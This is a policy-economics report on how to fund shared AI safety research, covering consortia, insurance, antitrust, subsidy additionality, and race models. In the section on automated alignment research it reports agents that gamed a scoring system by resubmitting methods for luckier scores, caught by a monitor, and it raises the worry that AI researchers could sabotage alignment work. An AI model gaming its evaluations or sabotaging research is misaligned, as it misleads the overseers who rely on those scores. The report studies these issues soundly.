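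EPRI was soon spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, it set up a centre that analysed what had gone wrong and passed the lessons to every operator. Membership was voluntary, but the system worked while each company had its own territory and lost nothing by helping the others. In the 1990s governments began to open electricity markets to competition. Power companies cut their research by about a third between 1993 and 1996, and EPRI had to let members choose and pay for individual programmes instead of funding them all. It still spends several hundred million dollars a year.

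| | SEMATECH | EPRI | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $200 million a year at first | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | A little over $10 million in total |
| Companies' payments | 1% of chip sales, within limits | In proportion to size | Voluntary gifts |
| Public help | Matching federal money | Regulators let members charge customers | None |
| What pushed companies together | Japanese competition | The threat of a federal tax | Worry about AI risk |

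Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made these schemes work. A few companies do most of the development, as in semiconductors, so it is easy to see who has not paid. The companies use similar methods and face many of the same problems. A serious accident at one would damage the reputation of all, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of every nuclear operator. If the Forum's six members each paid SEMATECH's annual maximum of $15 million, they would raise $90 million a year, about nine times what the AI Safety Fund has collected in total.

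AI lacks the government money or threat of government action that brought companies in other industries into joint research. No government has offered to match the Forum's fund. Power companies' support for joint research weakened after they began competing directly for customers in the 1990s, and AI developers already compete this way. The threat of a tax or a federal agency also looks weak, since the White House has told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to settle common standards among themselves before it does more, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

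The most useful lesson may come from SEMATECH's change of plan, when rivals that would not share their own methods were willing to pay for better suppliers. The nearest equivalents of those suppliers in AI are independent testers and makers of open safety tools, whose work every developer can use without revealing how it trains its models.

### Making an insurer pay for research

Trout argues for compulsory insurance, which could be another way to raise shared funds. Insurers in other industries have sometimes funded safety research because they pay out less when there are fewer accidents. Their incentive to do so depends heavily on how many companies they cover.

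Suppose that, in the example of the five developers, the public's gain of 30 ln G from safety research consists of avoided accidents for which the law now makes developers pay. Each developer could set up its own insurer, called a captive, but the captive would cover only its owner's accidents, so the incentive to fund research would not change. An insurer that covered all five would have reason to pay for research that made any of them safer. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by the companies it covers, would also count what the research is worth to its owners' businesses.

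| Who pays for the accidents | Units of research supplied |
|---|---|
| Each developer, through its own captive | 10 |
| Two competing insurers, each with half the losses | 15 |
| One outside insurer for all five | 30 |
| One mutual owned by all five | 50 |

Fifty is the efficient amount. A joint underwriting association, in which several insurers share the risk of every policy, would behave much like the single outside insurer. Either way, developers would pay for the research through their premiums, and none could avoid paying if the law required insurance.

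Trout favours an insurance mandate that covers catastrophic accidents, leaves out routine ones and bars pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Customers already punish a developer for routine faults in its products, but do little about catastrophes that harm other people. He would like the mandate to lead to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for a few major developers. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a law, and that the scheme would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of fault, or made them solely liable.

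Nuclear power is a somewhat encouraging precedent. American reactor operators own a mutual insurer that covers their plants and requires them to belong to the inspection body the industry set up after Three Mile Island. But that body works alongside a strong federal regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety comes from the insurer.

A company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to offset it with inspections, deductibles and higher premiums for careless clients, but they don't always succeed. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, encouraged superficial compliance or helped clients avoid liability by hiding information. Insurance improves safety only if its benefits exceed this harm.

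He also addresses the objection that nobody can price the risk of a frontier AI system, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A mutual is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary insurer, because its members share the total loss however the premiums are divided. But if the premiums are divided badly, careful members will resent subsidising careless ones.

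Insurance policies also limit how much they pay. If the policies in the example paid for only half of the accident harm, the mutual would buy 35 units of research instead of 50. For the very worst accidents, the limit removes most of the incentive to fund research, and insurers do not plan for claims after human extinction. Insurers might also lobby for rules that suit them, and a government might use the mandate as an excuse not to regulate AI directly.

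Finally, the mutual would have good reason to share its research with members but little reason to share it with anyone else. Unless the law required publication, the research would be a club good, and a developer abroad or a university laboratory might never see it.

### Competition law

Any of these schemes would involve agreements between rivals, which competition law regulates. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of them, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

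Antitrust law should usually allow AI companies to do safety research together. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models together are unlikely to raise serious concerns. A 1984 US law, since extended, directs courts to judge joint research ventures by their effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". If companies notify the government of a venture, anyone who successfully sues them over it can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. The protection covers contracts to do research and exchange the results, but not unnecessary exchanges of information about prices and costs, or agreements that restrict what members sell.

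A fund that pays universities and publishes their findings is well within these limits. An agreement to pause development if one company's model fails a safety test exceeds them, because each company would be promising its rivals to hold back its own products. Felstead proposes that Congress make a narrow exception for such pauses.

Legal uncertainty may deter companies even where the law would probably favour them. In December 2024 the federal agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. Those guidelines would have given frontier developers little reassurance, because their safe zones covered only partners with no more than a fifth of a market, or research ventures with at least three independent rivals. Companies can still ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a particular plan, but a private plaintiff could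 sue whatever the answer.

This question became a public dispute in September 2026, when Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety and slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the three leading companies were already talking about safety and did not need a waiver. The Justice Department's antitrust chief offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 official statement on sharing information about cyberattacks as a possible model.

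Nearly all of this argument was about coordinated slowing rather than paying for research. Competition law therefore looks like a weak explanation for why the AI Safety Fund is so small, since its members have had three years to enlarge it without anyone's permission.

### Secrets and newcomers

Secrecy limits what a joint fund can study. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, an unusual step for rivals, but they used only models they had already released. The AI Safety Fund's first round had the same restriction. The most worrying behaviour may appear first in an unreleased model, which a developer won't willingly show to a committee that includes its competitors. An independent laboratory could hold models from several companies and publish only its findings, if the companies trusted it.

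Incumbents could also steer shared research against newcomers. Suppose the members of a fund pay to develop a safeguard that costs $50 million a year to run, and regulators then make it the standard. A company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the safeguard, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. This would give the incumbents an advantage even if the research were honest and the safeguard effective. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's waiver on these grounds, saying that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

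The same worry surrounds the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. They have modelled it on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would write standards for outside testing, incident reporting and auditor qualifications. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face its first assessments, but 李 reports a fear that the standards could later shut such developers out.

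Stockbrokers are required by law to join their supervisory body and pay its fees. An AI body with the same power could charge every frontier developer and spend part of the money on shared tests, which would solve the free-rider problem. It could also use that power to keep competitors out of the market. A voluntary body would be less able to solve the free-rider problem or to exclude competitors.

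Publishing all the funded work would reduce the danger, because newcomers could then use the same tests and safeguards without joining. Setting dues in proportion to sales, without a minimum like SEMATECH's $1 million, would let small companies join cheaply. It would also help if people with no stake in any developer chose the grants, as they did at the AI Safety Fund until Meridian closed.

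## Do subsidies produce safety research that would not otherwise be done?

A fund can pay for good research and still add nothing if someone else would have paid for the same work. Additionality is the amount of research a subsidy produces beyond what people would have done without it. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on safety tests next year and then receives a $4 million government grant for them. If it spends $14 million in total, the grant has added its full amount. If it spends $11 million, the grant has added only $1 million, and the company has $3 million for other uses. Economists call this crowding out. The total could also rise to $16 million, perhaps because the grant pays for a laboratory that makes further tests worthwhile, in which case public money has crowded in private money.

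A subsidy can crowd out an equal amount of companies' own research. The five developers in the earlier example stop buying research once their shared pool reaches 4 units, whoever paid for it. If a foundation contributes 3 units, they cut their own purchases from 4 to 1 and the pool stays the same size. If it contributes 10, they buy nothing and the pool grows by 6, and if it contributes 50, the pool grows by 46. A small fund that pays for the same research as companies may therefore add nothing, while a large one mostly adds to the total. But in the example, all safety research is interchangeable. A fund of any size that pays for work no company was going to do adds all of that work.

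Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its grant. Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants doesn't isolate the grant's effect, because the winners usually had better projects already. No published study appears to have solved this problem for AI safety grants, so the best evidence comes from other fields, where economists have found cases in which grants were awarded almost at random.

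### Small grants to small companies

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives research grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many to fund. The officials don't know the cutoff when they rank the applicants, so a company just above it should be about as good as one just below. Comparing the two is called a regression discontinuity design.

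Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used the rankings of more than 4,500 companies that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a company's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250 per cent relative to an average of 12. It also raised employment by about 19 per cent and revenue by 15 per cent. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, had already found that an early award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital.

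Later and larger grants did much less. The follow-on award of up to $1 million doubled a company's weighted patents, a far smaller effect per dollar than the first-stage grant's, and had no detectable effect on staff or revenue. Each award a company had already won cut the effect of another first-stage grant on its patents by 20 per cent. Howell concludes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her work, that the early grants did not, on average, crowd out private money, but that grants to larger companies with many awards probably do.

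Santoleri et al. studied a European scheme in which some companies received an official mark of quality but no grant. Those companies did no better afterwards, so the money seems to have mattered more than the endorsement.

These results are encouraging for small first grants to new safety groups and independent engineers, who often have no other source of income. They provide little support for grants to frontier developers, which can raise billions of dollars from investors. Safety non-profits also differ from energy start-ups in having no venture capitalists to fund their next stage.

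Howell and colleagues also compared two kinds of competition at the US Air Force. In traditional competitions, officials specified what they wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while in open ones companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to have its technology adopted by the military, attract investment and file patents. Winning a traditional one had no measurable effect. Part of the difference came from the newer companies that the open competitions attracted, but open awards also did more for companies that had entered both kinds. This is a reason for caution about the Frontier Model Forum's plan to spend the rest of its money on narrow projects.

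### Public research that companies build on

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund grant applications in order of their scores until the budget runs out. If ten applications in one research area score close to the cutoff, about five should succeed, so an area where seven succeed has had a windfall. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used these windfalls to separate the effect of money from the promise of the research. They traced grants to the articles those grants supported, then to company patents that cited the articles. They also counted patents in related areas that cited no NIH work, so the total would be lower if the grants had displaced private research.

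An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, net of crowding out. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a funder that counted only patents for the targeted disease would have missed half the effect.

Britain's Alignment Project is closer to this arrangement than to the energy grants, since a public body pays outside researchers, who publish, and companies use what they can. The study suggests that companies build on such work rather than cut back their own research. But a drug company that builds on a public finding can end up with a patent and a product, while an AI developer that adopts a published method for detecting deception gets a safer, possibly slower model and perhaps nothing extra to sell.

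Public money can also change who can use the results. Howell and four colleagues tracked the later careers of staff on grants at 22 American universities. When federal funding fell, researchers published less, especially basic work, and became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents. The economists attribute this partly to a shift towards company funding, which comes with contracts that let the company keep the results. A safety grant to a university may therefore be useful even if a company would have paid for the same project, because the company might not have made the results public.

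### Tax relief and defence contracts

In 2008 Britain raised the asset limit for its more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compares companies on either side of the new limit. Those that qualified filed about 76 per cent more patents, and the effect lasted up to seven years. Companies working on similar technology also patented more. The paper estimates that the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of tax relief between 2006 and 2011.

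Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think the response was so large because many of the companies near the limit were short of money. Frontier developers are not, so a safety tax credit would probably prompt less extra research from them than from a start-up selling monitoring software. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite a study of Chinese companies in which about 30 per cent of the additional research was ordinary business spending relabelled as research. The share could be higher for a credit limited to safety, because the boundary between safety and capability research is less clear than the boundary between research and ordinary business.

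Defence spending provides evidence on a much larger scale. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) covers 26 industries in rich OECD countries over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this, the economists used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on how well any one industry is doing. These changes affect aerospace far more than textiles.

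"The Intellectual Spoils of War?", a study of defence research by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a rise of 5 to 6 per cent in privately funded research. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, about $3 billion of defence research brought in an estimated $1.9 billion of private money, or about 64 cents for each public dollar. The three economists suggest that public money may cover fixed costs, such as laboratories, and so make private projects profitable. Open safety tools could work this way, since Apollo Research saved months of engineering by adopting one, Inspect. But aircraft makers expect to sell aircraft to the government that funds their research, and most safety research has no comparable customer. The economists also warn that their result does not mean defence research is the best way to encourage innovation.

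### Paying more for the same people

Measuring research in dollars can overstate the effect of a subsidy, because some of the money may go to higher pay instead of more research. Most research spending is salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more, employers compete for roughly the same people and pay rises. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage data and found the largest increases among scientists connected with defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. At that rate, a reported 15 per cent increase in research might really be 10 to 11.5 per cent. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no subsidy, and they respond by doing less research.

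This criticism applies most strongly to the defence study, because it measures private research in money and relies on the fields where Goolsbee found the largest pay rises. However, Moretti and colleagues also found gains in productivity, which higher salaries alone would not produce. Counting patents avoids the problem of inflated spending, though a winning company may still gain staff at a losing company's expense.

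The same thing could happen in AI safety. At the illustrative cost of $400,000 each used earlier, 600 technical researchers cost $240 million a year. If funders add $24 million and pay stays the same, they can hire 60 more people. If the extra demand raises the cost of each researcher by 5 per cent, $12 million goes to the 600 already in the field and the rest pays for about 29 newcomers.

Whether subsidies produce more research or just raise researchers' pay depends on how scarce the researchers are. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They reported many talented junior applicants but a shortage of senior people to supervise them. Even organisations that had money were turning juniors away, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality of the work falls. *Talent Constraints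 in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reached a similar conclusion. MATS relies on donations for its training programmes, so it has an interest in the subject, and neither source shows that grants have raised pay.

On this evidence, a grant that lets one organisation hire a senior researcher away from another may add very little. Funders could instead try to increase the number of researchers, an option Romer (2001) raised for science in general in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. More fellowships for beginners will not help much if nobody has time to supervise the fellows, so funders would do better to pay experienced people to mentor, or to attract established researchers from other fields. The Alignment Project did some of this recruiting when it funded the economists Bergemann and Morris. The number of applications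 it turned down is some evidence that people were willing to do more work than it had money to fund.

### Can automated researchers replace scarce ones?

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, the shortage of people would matter less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

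For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on several public benchmarks. The score measured how much of the original model's gap to a perfect result the method closed, so raising a result from 40 to 70 per cent closed half the gap. A method scored zero overall if any one benchmark did not improve, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

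The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers chose one method per fault and applied it to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults they worked on, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each person received $150 an hour. Five agents working for two full days would therefore cost at most $960, less than paying one person for eight hours.

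The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The $4 also excludes the cost of the chips for training and of choosing and checking the benchmarks. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, and none of these became a reported result.

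In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a set of Petri audits, against 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is striking for so few examples, but the result covers only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

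All of this depends on having a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Even if the AI systems doing this research do not try to sabotage it, their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A developer would then be confident in a model that was not safe.

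Automation also seems to make already scarce people more valuable. MATS's interviewees reported that senior engineers get far more from AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

So for faults that researchers can already measure, the limit on research may shift from people to computing, though it may shift much less elsewhere. Subsidies for computing would be less prone to the problem Goolsbee described, because safety researchers buy too little computing to affect its price. The cheap experiments used half an hour on one chip, but Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, and studying those would take many long runs.

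Cheap automation also weakens the case for subsidising this kind of work. A company that can fix a measurable fault for a few thousand dollars will probably do it without a subsidy. A grant would add more if it paid for a test of a fault that nobody can yet measure, because the agents need such a test before they can work on the fault.

### When safety research is also product research

It is hardest to tell whether a subsidy produced additional safety research when the work also advances capabilities. Critics argue that training from human feedback mainly helped to turn language models into products and drew more money into the race to improve them. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, replied in 2023 that companies would soon have solved the same commercial problem anyway, and that holding the method back would only have led to a more sudden jump in capabilities later. If he is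 right, the research did little harm, but paying for it also added little.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. A funder that pays for a higher score on such a benchmark is paying for an improvement that the next, larger model would have brought anyway. The paper proposed limiting the term "safety research" to goals that are measurably separable from general capability.

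The experiment by Chen and colleagues partly answers this question, though it was not designed to. The agents improved safety scores on models of a fixed size, with only half an hour of training and no stronger model to copy, so growth in general ability is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the capability check only rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and would not have flagged a method that made the model better at them.

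Overlap also has an advantage, because developers readily adopt methods that make their products better. Research with no commercial use at all may add a great deal to knowledge and then sit unused. A funder therefore has to consider both whether a company would have paid for the work and whether developers will use it. These made-up figures assume that every project succeeds:

| Project | Chance that a company would fund it anyway | Chance that developers would use it | Chance that the grant puts a new method into use |
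|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions better | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| A theory of what makes a system an agent | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| A cheaper safeguard against misuse | 40% | 70% | 42% |

The last column multiplies the chance that no company would have funded the project by the chance that developers would use the result. The safeguard scores highest because companies have only a weak reason to invent it but a fair reason to use it once it exists. The figures don't include how much harm each method would prevent, so a theory that would prevent far more harm could still be the best choice.

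### Questions a funder could ask

A funder can't run a controlled experiment on each application, but it can look for signs that a project needs the money:

- Would customers pay for the result, or would it reduce the developer's costs? If so, a company will probably do the work.
- Could the findings embarrass a developer or help someone sue it? If so, a company is unlikely to pay for the work.
- Do scores on the benchmark rise by themselves as models get larger? The funder can check this cheaply by testing existing models of several sizes.
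- Who will do the work, and what would they do otherwise? Moving a researcher from one safety project to another adds only the difference in value between the two.
- Is this the applicant's first grant, and is the group short of cash? In the energy programme, the gains were largest for young companies and shrank with each repeat award.
- If a company would pay for the work, would it publish the results? If not, the grant may still buy openness.

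Applicants have every reason to give helpful answers, and few will admit that their research would go ahead without the grant.

Officials, too, may not want to know whether a project would have gone ahead without a subsidy, because they get credit for projects that succeed, and those are often the ones a company would have backed. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten suggests that governments should reward programme managers for choosing socially valuable proposals rather than for funding what firms would do anyway, but he thinks such a system would be difficult to run.

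A more practical check is to follow up with applicants who narrowly missed funding, such as the 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund. The grants probably added a good deal if most of these teams dropped their projects, and less than they appear to if most found money elsewhere and did the same research. Forty-one teams are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison would be fairer among proposals that reviewers scored about equally. But AISI already knows who the applicants are, and other funders could enlarge the sample by adding applicants they narrowly rejected.

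## Would more shared safety research lower the risk?

A subsidy can pay for research that nobody would otherwise have done and still leave AI systems as dangerous as before if developers don't use the results. Once one team publishes a good method, everyone has it and discovering it again adds nothing, but each developer still has to do the work of applying it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions.

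### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

In the earlier example of five developers and a shared pool, research adds up, so a unit counts the same whichever developer contributes it. Economists traditionally assumed that all public goods worked this way. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described the two other patterns that Blomquist and colleagues apply to countries, in which only the largest or only the smallest contribution counts. The smallest counts, for example, when each landowner on an island builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. Whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch, so an owner gains nothing by building higher than his neighbours.

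The economist Scott Barrett later used a similar scheme to sort the public goods that countries share, and added goods that depend on restraint. Grace (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to advanced AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*. The examples in the third column are Barrett's.

| Kind of good | What decides the supply | Example | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | The largest single effort | Defence against asteroids | Discovering how to detect deception |
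| Total effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Limiting climate change | Finding faults in a shared set of tests |
| Weakest effort | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Running safeguards on every model that could help make a weapon |
| Mutual restraint | What everyone refrains from doing | Not using nuclear weapons | Not rushing development to beat a rival |

Grace classed the technical problem of making advanced AI safe, considered in isolation, as a best-effort good. She was writing about a future in which governments lead AI development, and thought some government would probably make a serious attempt at the problem if there were no race. Under Barrett's scheme, money helps more with best-effort goods than with mutual restraint. Countries may need to share the cost of a best-effort good but can usually enforce the agreement without trouble, whereas mutual restraint needs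 no shared budget and is hard to enforce.

Free riding should be worst for best-effort goods, because any contribution smaller than the largest is wasted. It should be mildest for weakest-effort goods, because anyone who contributes less lowers the result for themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The finding is not very reassuring for AI, though, because a developer whose accidents mostly harm outsiders loses little by being the weakest link.

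### Three developers

Suppose two careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90), or about 11.8 per cent.

| | Careful developers | Careless developer | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% each | 10% | 11.8% |
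| The careful developers halve their risk | 0.5% each | 10% | 10.9% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 1% each | 5% | 6.9% |
| All three halve their risk | 0.5% each | 5% | 5.9% |

Halving the one high risk reduces the total risk more than five times as much as halving both low ones. Even if the careful developers never had another accident, the total risk would still be 10 per cent.

The example is almost a weakest-effort good, but the careful developers' improvements still lower the risk. They would make no difference if the accidents had a common cause. Suppose that one attacker tries the same tricks on all three models, and every trick that works on a careful developer's model also works on the careless developer's. The chance of at least one accident is then exactly 10 per cent, and only the careless developer can lower it.

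### How cheaper methods might bring in the careless developer

A funder can make safety measures cheaper, even if it can't make a careless developer care more about safety. Suppose that halving its accident risk would cost each developer $100 million a year. The careful developers would pay because they value the reduction at $150 million, but the careless one values it at $40 million and would not.

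If new research cuts the cost to $50 million, the careful developers save a combined $100 million a year, but no developer becomes safer. If it cuts the cost to $30 million, the careless developer pays it too, and the joint risk falls from 10.9 to 5.9 per cent. Lowering the alignment tax can therefore have no effect on risk at first and then reduce it sharply, so a funder who stops before the risk falls may conclude that the research failed.

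Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, analysed a game in which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and found that lowering even one player's costs benefits all players. This theoretical result supports directing subsidies at the least careful AI developer. That would mean paying for versions of a safety method that work on that developer's models and don't need a large engineering team, even if they are less interesting as research.

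### What developers have adopted

There is little evidence about how widely developers adopt safety methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found limited evidence of how well these worked in the long term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Neither includes a count of which developers use which methods, and nobody else appears to have published one.

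Developers seem more willing to adopt a free method when it is also cheap to use, though the two cases from earlier sections can't establish this. Several competing developers use the testing framework Inspect, which saves them engineering work. But some of Anthropic's rivals don't use safeguard classifiers, which make a model more expensive to run.

The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* argues that safety research could raise the risk. It predicts that financial incentives will lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious developers will resist those incentives because of their leaders' values. In the post's main scenario, only the cautious developers adopt new safeguards, which slow them down and let the reckless ones pull ahead.

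This could raise the risk if the danger comes mainly from whoever wins. If only the winner of a race can cause the accident, and the three developers in the example are equally likely to win, the risk is the average of 1, 1 and 10 per cent, which is 4 per cent. If the two careful developers then adopt a safeguard that halves their own risk but slows them enough to raise the careless developer's chance of winning to 60 per cent, the overall risk rises to 6.2 per cent. An increase in that chance from 33 to 37 per cent would be enough to cancel the benefit of the safeguard. These figures assume a very large difference in care between the developers, and the post contains no measurements, but they show why lost speed may matter more than the price of a safeguard.

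### How a race uses up safety gains

A safety method may not make AI safer even if every developer adopts it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, starts with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

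More shared safety research may not lower the risk, because of risk compensation. People who feel safer take more risks, as some drivers may do when they wear seatbelts. This usually removes only part of the benefit of seatbelts. But AI companies also have rivals, so they may use a safety improvement to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk, which can remove the whole benefit.

Companies that already push performance as far as is practical can't respond to a safety improvement by speeding up, so any improvement lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that improvements may help most when companies don't care much about safety, because such companies are the most likely to be at that limit already. A fairly careful company has been holding back, so it has room to speed up. This is a second reason to aim research at careless developers. In some versions of the model a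 safety improvement raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the necessary assumptions very unlikely to hold in practice.

People in experimental races respond to their rivals, though not quite as researchers predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. This chance was capped at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

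The experiment did not support the researchers' predictions that a higher maximum would make people safer and that a taste for risk would make them less safe. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent. Looking for other patterns afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. These patterns need to be replicated because the researchers found them after the fact. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer puts outsiders at risk too.

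Competition doesn't always work against safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* found that businesses competing for customers may invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. But it covers harms such as toxicity, malicious use and misinformation, whereas the models of racing cover a disaster that hurts every competitor.

### Should a government subsidise the leader or the laggard?

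Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how the price of computing affects safety in a race. In their model each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is p and its safety is s:

p = B × (performance computing)^β

s = A × (safety computing)^α × p^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of causing no disaster is s / (1 + s). In the main version, the chance that nobody causes a disaster is the product of each developer's chance of causing none, as in the example of the three developers. The key quantity, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as a system grows more powerful, and so how steep the alignment tax is.

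Suppose α and β are both 1/2, and a lower price leads a developer to buy four times as much computing for safety and for performance. The extra safety computing doubles s. The extra performance computing doubles performance, which multiplies s by 2^(−θ). If s was 9 to begin with, meaning a 10 per cent chance of disaster, that chance falls to 7.3 per cent when θ is 0.5 and rises to 13.6 per cent when θ is 1.5.

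Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when identical developers chose their own spending. More expensive computing makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. A levy on chips would therefore improve safety directly if safety gets much harder as models improve, and reduce it otherwise. Nobody knows which case is true. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with computing than on how performance does.

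A government could also subsidise one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse, because rivals are still close behind and the favoured developer spends much of the subsidy on performance. The result also assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A company that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might use the cheap computing to go faster, and the government would have helped to create a monopolist.

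When a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, the right recipient depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one of which got twice as much performance from the same computing, and let the subsidised one pay half price. If safety becomes moderately harder, it is best to subsidise the leader, because helping the laggard narrows the gap and both then cut corners to win. If safety becomes much harder, it is best to subsidise neither. If performance and safety hardly conflict, it is better to subsidise the laggard than the leader, because a laggard that falls further behind cuts corners to keep up.

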